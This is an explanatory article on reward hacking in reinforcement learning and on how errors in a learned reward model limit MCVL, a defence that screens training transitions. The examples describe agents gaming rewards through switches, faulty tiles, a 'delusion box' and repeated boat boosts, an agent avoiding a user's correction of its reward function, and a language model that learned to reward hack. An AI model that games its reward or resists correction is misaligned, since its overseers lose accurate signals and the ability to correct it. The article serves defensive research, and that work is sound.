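# How errors in a learned reward model limit defences against reward hacking

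## Learned reward models and the defences that depend on them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. The designer picks a reward that stands for a task, such as driving to an address or giving a useful answer. The reward seldom captures the whole task, and training strengthens any behaviour that raises it, whether or not the designer wanted that behaviour. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its reward in an unwanted way. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) gives the example of an agent that should stack blocks but is rewarded for the height of a block's bottom face. The agent may learn to turn the block over instead of stacking it.

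Several defences against reward hacking use a reward model, a function (now usually a neural network) that predicts from past data how much reward a piece of behaviour should earn. These predictions determine which behaviour the defence reinforces or which data it learns from. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that learned rewards often fail to generalise beyond the behaviour in their training data. A hack that nobody anticipated probably lies outside that data.

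### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

The running example in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) is enough to define the terms used here. An agent walks on a small grid and can push rocks and diamonds. At each time step, its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

A policy gives the probability of each action in every state of the world. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions. The discounted return of a trajectory is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the sum of its rewards with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Suppose a diamond lies two pushes from the goal area, and a policy pushes it in and leaves it there. The rewards are 0, 0, and then 1 at every later step. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. A value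 function estimates the return still to come from a given state and action. Once the diamond is in place, that return is 10.

The occupancy measure of a policy is how often the policy visits each state and action, again with later visits discounted, scaled so that the shares add up to one. Here the starting position has a share of 0.10, the position after one push 0.09, and the position with the diamond in the goal area 0.81. Dividing the average reward under these shares by 1 − γ gives the return, 0.81 / 0.1 = 8.1.

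This identity holds for every policy and every reward function, and much of the theory of reward-model error depends on it. An error in a state's reward distorts a policy's estimated return in proportion to the time the policy spends in that state. A reward model can therefore be very wrong about a corner of the grid and still give the right return for every policy that avoids the corner, but its estimate will be very wrong for a policy that settles there.

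### Intended reward, observed reward and reward model

The intended reward, also called the "true" or "gold" reward, expresses what the designer wants, and the agent never receives it. The observed reward is the signal that the environment or a group of human labellers supplies. In the version of the gridworld that Opryshko and colleagues use, the agent can throw a switch that raises the observed reward for a rock in the goal area from −1 to +10, while the intended reward stays at −1.

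Suppose now that training moves the agent from the diamond policy to one that throws the switch and has a rock in the goal area four steps after the start. The observed return rises from 8.1 to about 65.6, and the intended return falls from 8.1 to about −6.6. That is reward hacking in the sense Opryshko and colleagues give it. Write J(π, R) for the expected return of policy π under the observed reward R, and R* for the intended reward. An update from π to π′ induces reward hacking if

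J(π′, R) > J(π, R) and J(π′, R*) < J(π, R*).

The same test applies when the agent optimises a reward model instead of the observed reward. Whichever one it optimises is the proxy, meaning the stand-in for the intended reward.

Other definitions attach to different objects. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask about a pair of reward functions: a proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Because return is linear in the occupancy measure, this is a very strong demand. Unless the two rewards pull in exactly the same direction, some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Over the set of all randomised policies the condition therefore survives only in degenerate cases, where one reward is constant or, in the gloss of Laidlaw and colleagues, where the proxy is a rescaled copy of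 the true reward. (With a finite list of policies, less trivial unhackable pairs always exist.)

Laidlaw and colleagues use the true reward earned by a known reference policy as a threshold. They consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour, which excludes absurd cases such as the true reward with its sign reversed. They call a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition of hackability and describes it as less strict than the one Skalse and colleagues use. The definition by updates suits a defence that inspects updates one at a time.

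The reward model is distinct from both the observed reward and the intended reward. Its training data come from the observed reward, so it can differ from the intended reward in two ways. The labels may be wrong, and the model may generalise incorrectly from correct labels to new cases. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report a clear case of wrong labels. Human raters judged a simulated robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object because the raters could not tell this apart from reaching for the object. Even a reward model that predicted those raters' judgements perfectly would have rewarded this behaviour.

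In the gridworld, narrowing one of the two gaps can widen the other. A model fitted before the agent found the switch has been trained only on rocks worth −1. If it still predicts −1 after the agent throws the switch, its prediction matches the intended reward but not the observed one, and a defence can exploit that difference. If the same model is fitted on data from after the switch, it will learn the observed +10 instead. A low prediction error on observed rewards is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model tracks the intended reward.

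### Fitting a reward model

When the environment supplies a numerical reward at every step, the reward model is usually trained by regression. The designer collects states, actions and observed rewards, then fits the model to predict those rewards, typically by minimising the mean squared error. The predictions are on the same scale as the original reward, so one can add them along a trajectory and compare the sum with an actual return.

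No such number exists for tasks such as writing a summary, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers have commonly used to adapt language models to human preferences, starts from such judgements. In Casper and colleagues' description, the developer samples outputs from an initial model, collects human feedback on them, fits a reward model to the feedback, and then trains the language model to score well on the reward model. RLHF usually treats a whole response as a single action and the user's prompt as the state.

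The standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a score r and that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Dividing through by exp(r(A)) shows that the probability depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training chooses the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising a cross-entropy loss, the sum of −log P over those choices.

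The comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3.2 has no meaning on its own, and a defence that rejects everything below a fixed score needs some further calibration. If response A beats response B in every recorded comparison, the loss keeps falling however large the gap between their scores becomes. Developers add a regularising term partly to limit this growth. The formula also treats the raters as one person with consistent but noisy preferences. Real groups of raters disagree, and the fitted score averages over their disagreement.

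### Best-of-N sampling and KL divergence

A reward model can improve outputs without further training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N responses from a fixed policy, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. With N = 1, the reward model has no influence. As N grows, the choice depends more on the reward model's scores, including any that are too high.

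Researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far a new policy π has moved from a reference policy π₀. It is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under π₀. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical. If π₀ gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and π swaps them, the divergence is about 1.76 with natural logarithms. It is infinite if π can produce a response that has zero probability under π₀. Best-of-N sampling stays fairly close to its source policy by this measure, with a divergence of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or roughly 1.8 for N = 16.

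### Three uses of a learned reward in a defence

The most direct use of a learned reward model is to train the agent on the model's score instead of the raw signal. Casper and colleagues count this among the advantages of RLHF, since a reward learned from human judgement can reduce hacking compared with a hand-written formula. However, the optimiser then moves towards the highest score it can find, so overrating can do more harm than underrating. The agent passes up a good behaviour that the model underrates, but it may end up doing little except a single bad behaviour within its reach that the model overrates. This use therefore needs a model that overrates nothing important that the agent can reach, which is a far stronger requirement than good average accuracy.

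A defence can also train the agent on the observed reward and use the learned reward to decide which training data or updates to accept. Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), the method of Opryshko and colleagues, does this with each new observation. It compares the scores of two futures, one in which the agent learns from the new data and one in which it does not, and rejects the data if learning from it leads to the lower score. The decision depends only on the order of the two scores, so an error that inflates both by the same amount does no harm.

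The comparison is difficult because the gate must score a hacking policy correctly even though its initial training data, the seed dataset, contains no hacking. If the gate wrongly accepts a hack, the hack enters the training data. In MCVL the reward model keeps learning from that data, so one wrong acceptance can corrupt later decisions. The gate can also wrongly reject a legitimate improvement, which the agent then loses.

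RLHF usually combines replacement with a restraint. Training maximises the model's score minus a penalty for leaving a reference policy, commonly

average score under π − β × KL(π, π₀),

where β sets the price of departure. The reward model now has to be right mainly about behaviour that the reference policy already shows fairly often, which is also where the labels came from. It may be badly wrong elsewhere, provided the penalty is strong enough to keep the agent away. This lighter demand on the model brings a demand on the reference policy, which must itself be acceptable, and it costs something even when everything works, because a strong penalty holds back good departures along with bad ones. Laidlaw and colleagues further argue that the penalty should compare occupancy measures, and use a different divergence, since two policies with similar action probabilities can reach very different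 states.

### Judging changes by the current utility function

The gate grew out of a theoretical question about what standard an agent that can rewrite its own program would use to evaluate a change to its goals. Everitt and colleagues say that Jürgen Schmidhuber (2007) was perhaps the first to encounter this problem, when he designed a self-rewriting program called the Gödel machine. His answer was that the agent should evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function.

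*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) examined whether different kinds of agent would modify themselves to their own detriment. Its test was the Simpleton Gambit, an offer of very high reward that, according to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* entry, requires the agent to give up all further choice of action. A companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau), considered tampering with the agent's inputs instead of its code. The agent can use a "delusion box" to overwrite its observations, including its reward. An agent that maximises reward sets the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 forever. Ring and Orseau argue that it does so at the latest when its estimated probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward it expects without using the box. For r̄ = 0.5, that threshold is two thirds.

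*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of from its observations. In the paper's two worked examples, falsifying observations makes the model less accurate and lowers expected utility, so the agent does not use the mechanism that falsifies them. Hibbard also proved that an agent that evaluates successors by its present utility function will not replace that function. The proof assumes that the discount rate is constant, that the environment cannot read or modify the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain.

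Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, removed the last assumption and distinguished three kinds of agent. Their example is a chess program that discovers a command for resetting its own utility function to a constant 1. A "hedonistic" agent, which scores each future by the utility function it will have by then, issues the command. An "ignorant" agent, which does not foresee that a rewrite changes its later actions, is indifferent and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent foresees the change, scores it by its current utility function and declines, because after the reset it would no longer try to win at chess. Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications.

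The proof has two limits that matter for later defences. It covers changes to the utility function but leaves open whether the agent would tamper with the chessboard program that supplies the function's input. It also measures success by the initial utility function, so a realistic agent resists correction even when that function is mistaken. The paper concedes that safety of this kind "is of little consolation if the original utility function is bad".

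The 2019 paper on reward tampering used the rocks and diamonds example to examine that last problem. In its version, the agent starts with a reward function that wrongly favours rocks, and a visit to the user's square would correct it. One agent scores the future by its current reward function and plans for how a correction would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. A second agent also uses its current function but plans as though no correction could change its later behaviour. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

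All of these analyses assume that the agent can evaluate its utility function exactly. Opryshko and colleagues call the shared principle "current utility optimisation" and found no earlier practical evaluation of it. Their implementation replaces the exact function with a reward model and a value function, both fitted to data, and the guarantee includes a term for the accuracy of the two.

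## Screening training data with a learned evaluator

MCVL is added to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, the base learner. The base learner stores past experience as transitions in a replay buffer and trains on small random batches of them. Each transition records one time step: the state s, the action a, the observed reward r and the next state s′. MCVL controls which transitions enter the buffer. It does not restrict the agent's exploration or change the rewards of the transitions it accepts.

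Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL with two base learners, DDQN and TD3. DDQN suits tasks with a few possible actions. Its network estimates the value of every action in the current state, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. TD3 suits continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints. An actor network chooses the action, and critic networks estimate its value. Both algorithms can learn from transitions produced by an older or different policy, as MCVL requires.

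### How MCVL decides on a transition

Before screening begins, MCVL fits a reward model to the observed rewards in the seed dataset and trains a value function on the same data. The agent then enters the full environment, where hacking is possible, and MCVL screens each new transition.

1. It compares the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If they differ by less than a threshold δ, the transition enters the buffer without further checks.
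2. Otherwise, MCVL makes two copies of the agent's networks and trains each for l updates. One copy trains on the buffer as it stands, and the other on the buffer plus the new transition. The live agent does not change.
3. MCVL runs the two resulting policies for n steps from each of k starting states. The evaluator, frozen at its current parameters, scores both.
4. If the copy that trained on the transition scores at least as high as the other copy, the transition enters the buffer. If it scores lower, MCVL discards the transition and resets the environment to a starting state.
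5. The live agent and the reward model then take one ordinary training step on a batch from the buffer.

The score of a single run is an n-step return:

Ĝ = R̂(s₀, a₀) + γR̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ).

Here R̂ is the learned reward model and Q is the learned value function, which accounts for rewards after step n. The designer sets the discount factor γ and the length n. A transition model, which can be another learned network or the simulator itself, gives the next state for each state and action. Observed rewards do not appear in the formula and affect the score only through what R̂ and Q have already learned from them.

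The values of γ and n determine how much the score depends on each learned part. In most of the gridworld experiments, γ is 0.95 and n is 30, so the value function's term has a weight of about 0.21. In the two longest robot tasks, γ is 0.99 and n is 1,000, so that weight is less than 0.0001 and the score depends almost entirely on the reward model.

MCVL freezes the evaluator only during a comparison, so the standard it applies can change over the course of training. Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's scores for both copies are within ε of their intended returns, the gate never accepts a transition that would lower the intended return by more than 2ε.

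Several details of the procedure address failures found in preliminary experiments. The first version trained only one copy, with the new transition, and compared it with the current policy. The copy had trained for longer, which sometimes made it better at the legitimate task and could hide the harm from a hack. Training a second copy for the same number of updates removes this advantage. Both copies also start their runs from the same states, with the same random seeds, so that luck affects them equally.

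Short runs also caused failures, because a good policy sometimes had to cross several low-reward states before it reached a high-reward one. It then scored below a hacking policy that stayed where it was. Increasing the run length, n, solved this. In Rocks and Diamonds, the gridworld with the reward switch, the runs at first started from the agent's current state. Once a rock was in the goal area, neither policy could remove it, so every comparison gave the same result. The runs now start from the environment's initial state.

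The reset after a rejection addresses a similar problem. Without it, the gate sometimes missed a second hacking transition in the same episode. The buffer no longer held the steps leading from the start of the episode to that transition, so the copy could not learn to reach the hack, and the gate could not detect the danger from the copy's policy.

The copy that trains with the new transition also sees it far more often than it would under random sampling. With a buffer of 1,000 transitions, batches of 32 and 500 updates, random sampling would pick a given transition about 16 times. MCVL adds it to every batch, so the copy trains on it 500 times. Opryshko and colleagues do this to make the comparison less noisy. As a result, the forecast measures something closer to the effect of repeating the same experience many times than to the effect of adding one entry to the buffer. This helps expose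 a hack, because an agent that has learned one will repeat it. It could also lead MCVL to reject a harmless transition that distorts the policy only when the copy trains on it this often.

### An accepted and a rejected transition in Box Moving

Opryshko and colleagues designed a small gridworld, Box Moving, to illustrate these decisions. The agent moves up or down a corridor. When it steps on an arrow, a box moves in the arrow's direction. The agent receives a reward of +1 for moving the box up and −1 for moving it down. The intended task is to move the box up. A box that reaches the top returns to the centre, so the agent can keep earning reward by alternating between two up-arrows.

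The seed dataset comes from the Safe version of the corridor. The Full version adds a faulty tile at the bottom that gives a reward of +5 each time the agent presses it. An agent that keeps returning to this tile also keeps stepping on down-arrows, which move the box the wrong way.

Suppose the agent presses the faulty tile for the first time. The reward model's training data contains no reward of 5, so its prediction is far off and the full check begins. The copy that trains without the transition continues to alternate between up-arrows. The other copy learns that the bottom tile is valuable and, in a simplified version of the hack, starts to alternate between the tile and a down-arrow. Over 30 steps, with γ = 0.95, the observed rewards of this second policy add up to about 32.6, against 15.7 for the first, so an ordinary learner would adopt the hack.

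The frozen evaluator ranks the two policies the other way round. If the reward model predicts 0 for the tile and −1 for the down-arrow, the hacking policy scores about −7.7, leaving aside the value function's term. The other policy still scores 15.7, so MCVL rejects the transition. In this example, MCVL rejects the transition as long as the reward model predicts less than about 2.9 for the tile, so the prediction does not have to be exact.

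Opryshko and colleagues also built a No-Hack version, in which the +5 comes from a tile at the top and collecting it does not stop the agent from moving the box up. The first +5 is as unexpected as in the Full version and also triggers a full check, but the copy that trains on it still moves the box up. The evaluator has not learned about the extra reward, so it scores this copy neither higher nor lower, and the rule accepts ties. MCVL accepted every transition, and the agent learned the optimal policy. A filter that discarded every unexpectedly high reward would have discarded this +5 as well as the one in the Full version.

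### Results in seven tasks

The experiments cover four gridworlds and three robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Opryshko and colleagues themselves added the faulty rewards to the robot tasks. Two of these rewards imitate sensor failures. In Ant, hard footfalls saturate an accelerometer, and in HalfCheetah, an optical speed sensor is too close to the ground.

| Task | Intended behaviour | Source of misleading reward |
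|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move the box up | A tile that pays +5 |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach the goal without crossing a punishment cell | The cost of the cell depends on whether a supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | Keep the tomatoes watered | A bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Put diamonds in the goal area | A switch that makes rocks pay +10 |
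| Reacher | Move the tip of an arm to a target | A one-time +50 for holding the tip in a small fixed region for 15 steps |
| Ant | Walk forward | Ten times the contact force, when the force exceeds 400 and the speed exceeds 3.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | A bonus for a low front tip at speeds above 6 |

For each gridworld, the seed dataset comes from a Safe version of the environment without the hack. The robot tasks do not need a Safe version because an agent moving at random in the full environment is unlikely to trigger the faulty reward.

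The experiments compare MCVL with three alternatives. The base learner trains on the observed reward with no gate. The Oracle is the same base learner trained on the intended reward. The Frozen policy stops learning after the seed data. All of them start from the same pretrained networks and buffer. The reported results are averages over ten random seeds, with 95% confidence intervals.

The base learners hacked the reward, while MCVL ended close to the Oracle on intended performance in all seven tasks. In the robot tasks the Frozen policy did much worse than MCVL, so MCVL's success there came at least partly from learning new behaviour. In HalfCheetah its average was slightly below the Oracle's, though within the confidence interval. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that the gate sometimes rejected legitimate transitions there, or that the resets slowed learning.

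MCVL also reached good performance sooner than the Oracle in Box Moving, Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering. The paper's hypothesis, which was not tested separately, is that the gate rejects transitions that would sharply change the agent's behaviour early in training, so the agent learns in an easier order.

Ant is a less clear case of reward hacking than the others. A single step that triggers the bonus gives a reward of at least 4,000, yet the base learner had a lower return in evaluation than the Oracle, which never received the bonus. The authors suggest that pursuing high contact forces does not lead to a stable way of walking. MCVL may therefore have protected the agent from erratic training data as much as from a hack that increases reward.

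These results are good evidence that the whole system works in small environments, but weaker evidence that the gate itself helps, because in five of the seven tasks an agent trained on the frozen pretrained reward model without a gate also matched the Oracle. The paper describes the evaluation as a demonstration across different kinds of hack, not a controlled benchmark.

### The role of the true dynamics

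Scoring two policies requires a way to determine which states they will reach. Opryshko and colleagues used the environment's true dynamics for this, except in one additional test. The simulator supplied the states, and the reward model predicted the rewards. MCVL therefore had access to the exact states a hacking policy would reach, so the experiments mostly tested whether the evaluator could score those states correctly.

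This is harmless in a simulator, because the two policies run in a separate copy of the environment. A physical robot has no such copy, so scoring a suspected hack with the true dynamics would mean carrying it out. An agent outside a simulator would therefore need a learned transition model.

A learned model was tested only in Box Moving. A small network learned from 50 episodes of random movement to predict the next observation, and all the scoring runs used it. MCVL again avoided the hack and matched the Oracle. Both copies run in the same model, so an error in the model matters only if it changes which copy scores higher. However, a corridor with two directions of movement is very easy to predict, and the paper leaves learned models of more complex environments to future work.

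In Tomato Watering, MCVL prevented the hack only when it was also given a transition model that tracks the real state of the tomatoes. The bucket changes what the agent sees, and an evaluator that works from the same false observations cannot distinguish watered tomatoes from dry ones. The transition model supplies information that the agent could not have obtained from its own observations at the bucket.

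### Why the gate has to look many updates ahead

Training two copies for thousands of updates takes a lot of compute, and comparing the policy just before and just after a single update would take much less. Opryshko and colleagues tried this single-update comparison in Box Moving and found that it did not reliably prevent hacking.

The comparison fails because the reward model learns the faulty reward before the agent's behaviour changes. After the first press of the faulty tile, one update raises the tile's estimated value only slightly. The up-arrow still has the highest value, so the agent behaves as before and the comparison detects no problem. The transition stays in the buffer, and later updates raise the estimate further until one of them makes the agent choose the tile. By then the reward model has also trained on the +5, so both it and the value function rate the new behaviour higher,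 and the change passes the comparison.

Forecasting trains a copy of the model on the new information for long enough to show how the copy would use it. An evaluator that has not yet learned from that information then judges the copy.

A short statistical argument supports using longer forecasts. Suppose the score from one run has a variance of at most σ². If the two copies start from the same states, the difference between their average scores over k runs has a variance of at most 2σ²/k, regardless of the forecast length l. The expected difference is close to zero after one update and generally grows as the policies move apart, although the argument does not prove that it grows at every step. More training therefore makes a harmful transition easier to distinguish from noise without requiring more scoring runs.

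The Box Moving experiments tested forecasts of up to 500 updates. When the forecast used too few updates, the gate let some harmful transitions through, so it delayed the hack but did not prevent it. One suggested way to choose the forecast length l for a new task is to add an artificial transition that changes the optimal policy and count how many updates the agent needs to learn the new policy.

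Data attribution research, which measures how individual training samples affect a trained model, also finds that short-term effects can be misleading. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated how leaving out one sample changes the result of training with PPO, an algorithm that collects new data with its current policy in every round. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, some samples appeared harmful over a short horizon but improved the lander's behaviour over a longer one, and others showed the reverse. Judging samples by a single round also tended to overrate those from late in an episode.

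*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) uses the short-term approach, filtering out training records whose gradients suggest a harmful influence on the current round. Many of these records have advantage estimates that are far off or have the wrong sign. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's usual choice. Removing these records makes training more efficient. This filter could still miss a hack that takes many updates to change the agent's behaviour, as the one-update check did in Box Moving.

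Liu and colleagues' estimator, RL-IF, approximates how the small change from one sample carries through later updates, without retraining the agent. They compared its estimates with the actual effect of retraining without certain groups of samples. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect ordering, was about 0.19 in Ant and 0.22 in HalfCheetah, against 0.06 and 0.14 for an older method that ignores later training. A gate that must decide correctly about a single transition would still need far better estimates. RL-IF also measures influence on a return derived from the observed reward, so it would rate a successful hack as useful data. A defence would have to measure influence on the evaluator's score instead.

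A new sample changes the policy, and the changed policy then collects different data. In most tasks, MCVL's forecasts leave out this second effect because both copies train on a fixed buffer. Liu and colleagues also found that including it hardly changed their estimates in Ant and HalfCheetah. But those were ordinary control tasks, and a hack can lead an agent into states that its buffer barely covers. In Rocks and Diamonds, Opryshko and colleagues let the copies collect new data from the transition model during the forecast, which made detection more reliable.

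### Discarding or punishing a rejected transition

When MCVL discards a transition, it also loses the information that a hack exists. The agent may therefore return to the same tile many times, and MCVL has to check it each time. An alternative is to keep the transition but replace its reward with a large negative number, so that the agent learns to avoid the tile.

Opryshko and colleagues tested this in Box Moving and found it less effective. The punished transitions accumulate in the buffer and discourage the live agent from hacking, but both copies also train on that buffer in the next forecast. When the agent presses the tile again, the old punishments may keep the copy that receives the new +5 from learning the hack within l updates. The two copies then behave alike and score about the same, so the gate has no evidence against the new transition and, if it accepts ties, can let it in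 with its +5 intact.

This problem comes from forecasting, so it is not an argument against penalties in general. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model that had learned to reward hack in earlier training. A fixed penalty for each detected hack kept the hacking rate below 20%, and the true reward recovered and continued to improve. That training had no forecast for the penalty to disturb, but it needed direct knowledge of the true reward or of whether a response was a hack, whereas MCVL has to infer the harm from its evaluator.

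### Computing cost

Each full check requires 2l training updates and 2kn steps of scoring runs. In all four gridworlds, a check takes as many updates as the agent's entire training run in the Full version, which is 1,000 in Box Moving and 10,000 or 15,000 in the other three.

The robot tasks have longer training runs, so a single check matters less. Opryshko and colleagues measured the average time per seed on one eighth of an Nvidia H100 processor. MCVL increased it from 75 to 135 minutes for Reacher (1.8 times), from 68 to 206 for Ant (3.0 times) and from 65 to 272 for HalfCheetah (4.2 times). They attribute the differences mainly to how often the observed reward differed enough from the prediction to trigger a check.

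Full checks must have been rare for the slowdown to stay this low. In HalfCheetah, one check requires 20,000 updates, which would take about 1.3 minutes if each update takes as long as an ordinary training step. The additional 207 minutes would then allow at most about 160 checks in a run of a million steps, if the scoring runs took no time. A less accurate reward model would disagree with the observed reward more often and trigger more checks, so its errors would increase both the running time of the defence and the risk of a wrong decision.

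The networks in these experiments are also very small, with two hidden layers of 128 or 256 units. Copying and retraining such a network thousands of times is feasible on a single processor. The authors expect that reusing earlier calculations and running the scoring trajectories in parallel would make the process faster, but the amount of computation would still grow with the size of the network and the number of updates needed before a hack shows in the agent's behaviour.

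## How reward-model error enters the guarantee

Opryshko and colleagues express the accuracy of MCVL's evaluator as a single number, ε, and prove how much harm the gate can let through for a given ε. Write J*(π) for the intended return of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for the average score the evaluator gives it. The evaluator is ε-accurate over a set of policies if

|Ĵ(π) − J*(π)| ≤ ε for every policy π in the set.

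The set must contain both policies being compared: π⁺, from the copy trained on the new transition, and π⁰, from the copy trained without it.

### Three results from one assumption

Suppose MCVL accepts a transition. Its rule then implies Ĵ(π⁺) ≥ Ĵ(π⁰), and using the assumption once for each policy gives

J*(π⁺) ≥ Ĵ(π⁺) − ε ≥ Ĵ(π⁰) − ε ≥ J*(π⁰) − 2ε.

This proves the limit given in the previous section, that an accepted transition lowers intended return by at most 2ε. MCVL therefore rejects every transition that would lower it by more than 2ε. Opryshko and colleagues list these as two results, "bounded degradation" and "safety", but they are logically equivalent.

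The remaining result concerns good updates. If MCVL rejects a transition, then Ĵ(π⁺) < Ĵ(π⁰), and so

J*(π⁺) ≤ Ĵ(π⁺) + ε < Ĵ(π⁰) + ε ≤ J*(π⁰) + 2ε.

MCVL therefore never rejects a transition that would raise the intended return by more than 2ε.

If ε = 1 and π⁰ has an intended return of 10, its score lies between 9 and 11. A hacking policy with an intended return of 7 scores at most 8, so MCVL always rejects it. One with an intended return of 8.5 can score 9.5 while π⁰ scores 9, in which case MCVL accepts it. Either decision is possible when a policy's intended return differs from that of π⁰ by less than 2ε.

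The proof covers only transitions that go through the full comparison. Transitions with a mismatch smaller than δ skip it, so MCVL can catch a hack only if the hack's reward exceeds the reward model's prediction by more than δ. Opryshko and colleagues state this requirement when they explain how to choose δ.

### Splitting ε between the reward model and the value function

Opryshko and colleagues bound the errors of the reward model and the value function separately in an n-step score. Here ε_R is the reward model's largest error relative to the intended reward, over all states and actions, and ε_Q is the value function's largest error relative to the true future return of the policy being scored.

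At step t, the reward model's error is at most ε_R and the discount multiplies it by γᵗ. Adding these up from step 0 to step n − 1 gives a geometric series. The value function's error enters once, multiplied by γⁿ. The total is

ε ≤ ((1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)) · ε_R + γⁿ · ε_Q.

The gridworld experiments use γ = 0.95. If ε_R = 0.05 and ε_Q = 3, then with a single step the reward model contributes 0.05 to ε and the value function contributes 2.85, so the 2ε threshold is about 5.8. With 30 steps, the contributions are about 0.79 and 0.64, and the threshold falls to about 2.9. For comparison, a policy that earns a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 20.

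A longer run lowers the bound only if ε_Q is greater than ε_R/(1 − γ), which is 1 in this example. Lengthening the run reduces the contribution of value-function error but increases the accumulated reward-model error, which approaches ε_R/(1 − γ). The table compares the case above with one in which ε_Q is less than 1.

| Steps n | 2ε when ε_Q = 3 | 2ε when ε_Q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
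| 10 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Opryshko and colleagues expect the first case in practice, because the reward model scores what the new policy does during the run, whereas the value function was trained on other policies' behaviour and has to predict how this one will continue. That is plausible, but a given reward-model error also raises the threshold more as γ rises. In the two longest robot tasks, γ is 0.99 and n is 1,000, so the threshold is about 200ε_R. A maximum reward error of 2, which equals the mismatch δ that MCVL ignores in those tasks, would give a threshold of 400. A policy that earns 5 at every step has a discounted return of only 500.

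The decomposition also assumes that the runs use the environment's true dynamics, and that they are either deterministic or numerous enough to average out chance. A learned transition model adds another error. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) gives a bound for deterministic environments and plans whose actions do not depend on the state. The bound adds the reward model's error in the states the plan actually visits to a penalty for states the transition model predicts wrongly. The penalty assumes the maximum possible reward error for every wrong state, which the paper calls too pessimistic because a wrongly predicted state may still have a reasonable reward.

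Errors in the predicted states can also build up faster than errors in the rewards. In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026), reward-model error grows in proportion to the length of the run, while transition error can grow in proportion to its square. If each step adds one small error to the predicted state, the reward at step 30 is computed from a state with 30 small errors. Over 30 steps, the total is 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 small errors, compared with 55 over 10 steps. A learned transition model therefore puts a practical upper limit on n, even when the value function is poor.

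### How demanding the assumption is

To use the bound, a designer needs a value for ε_R. The reward model's average error on its training data does not provide one, because the average can be small while the error at a few inputs is large. In an example from *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 samples of a function of one variable. The average error was 0.0028, but the largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as great. Those samples were spread over the whole range of inputs, whereas MCVL's seed dataset contains no examples of hacking.

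More data may not close this gap. Berner and colleagues studied networks with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero and which MCVL's networks also use. They found that the number of samples needed to recover every such network of a given size, with a small error at every input, grows exponentially with the number of input variables and layers. For 15 input variables, seven layers and a modest limit on the network's weights, it exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe, even if the learner can choose each sample based on earlier ones. The number needed for a small average error grows only polynomially with the number of input variables.

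This theorem concerns the hardest function in a very large class, and Berner and colleagues note that knowing the function's structure can make the problem tractable. A small gridworld also has few enough states to check one by one. Still, the result rules out a general argument based on low average error, however much data produced that low error.

The gate can also work when ε_R is large, because the three results require only approximately correct returns for two particular policies. Bounding the maximum error, ε_R, is a convenient way to ensure this, though bounding the average error over visited states is a weaker requirement that also suffices. However, one of the two policies may be a hack, and the designer does not know in advance which states it will visit.

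Testing the reward model on new observed rewards would not establish ε_R either, because ε_R is the distance from the intended reward. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the course. A reward model trained on rewards for boosts could predict them perfectly and still have a large ε_R, and the gate would accept this behaviour.

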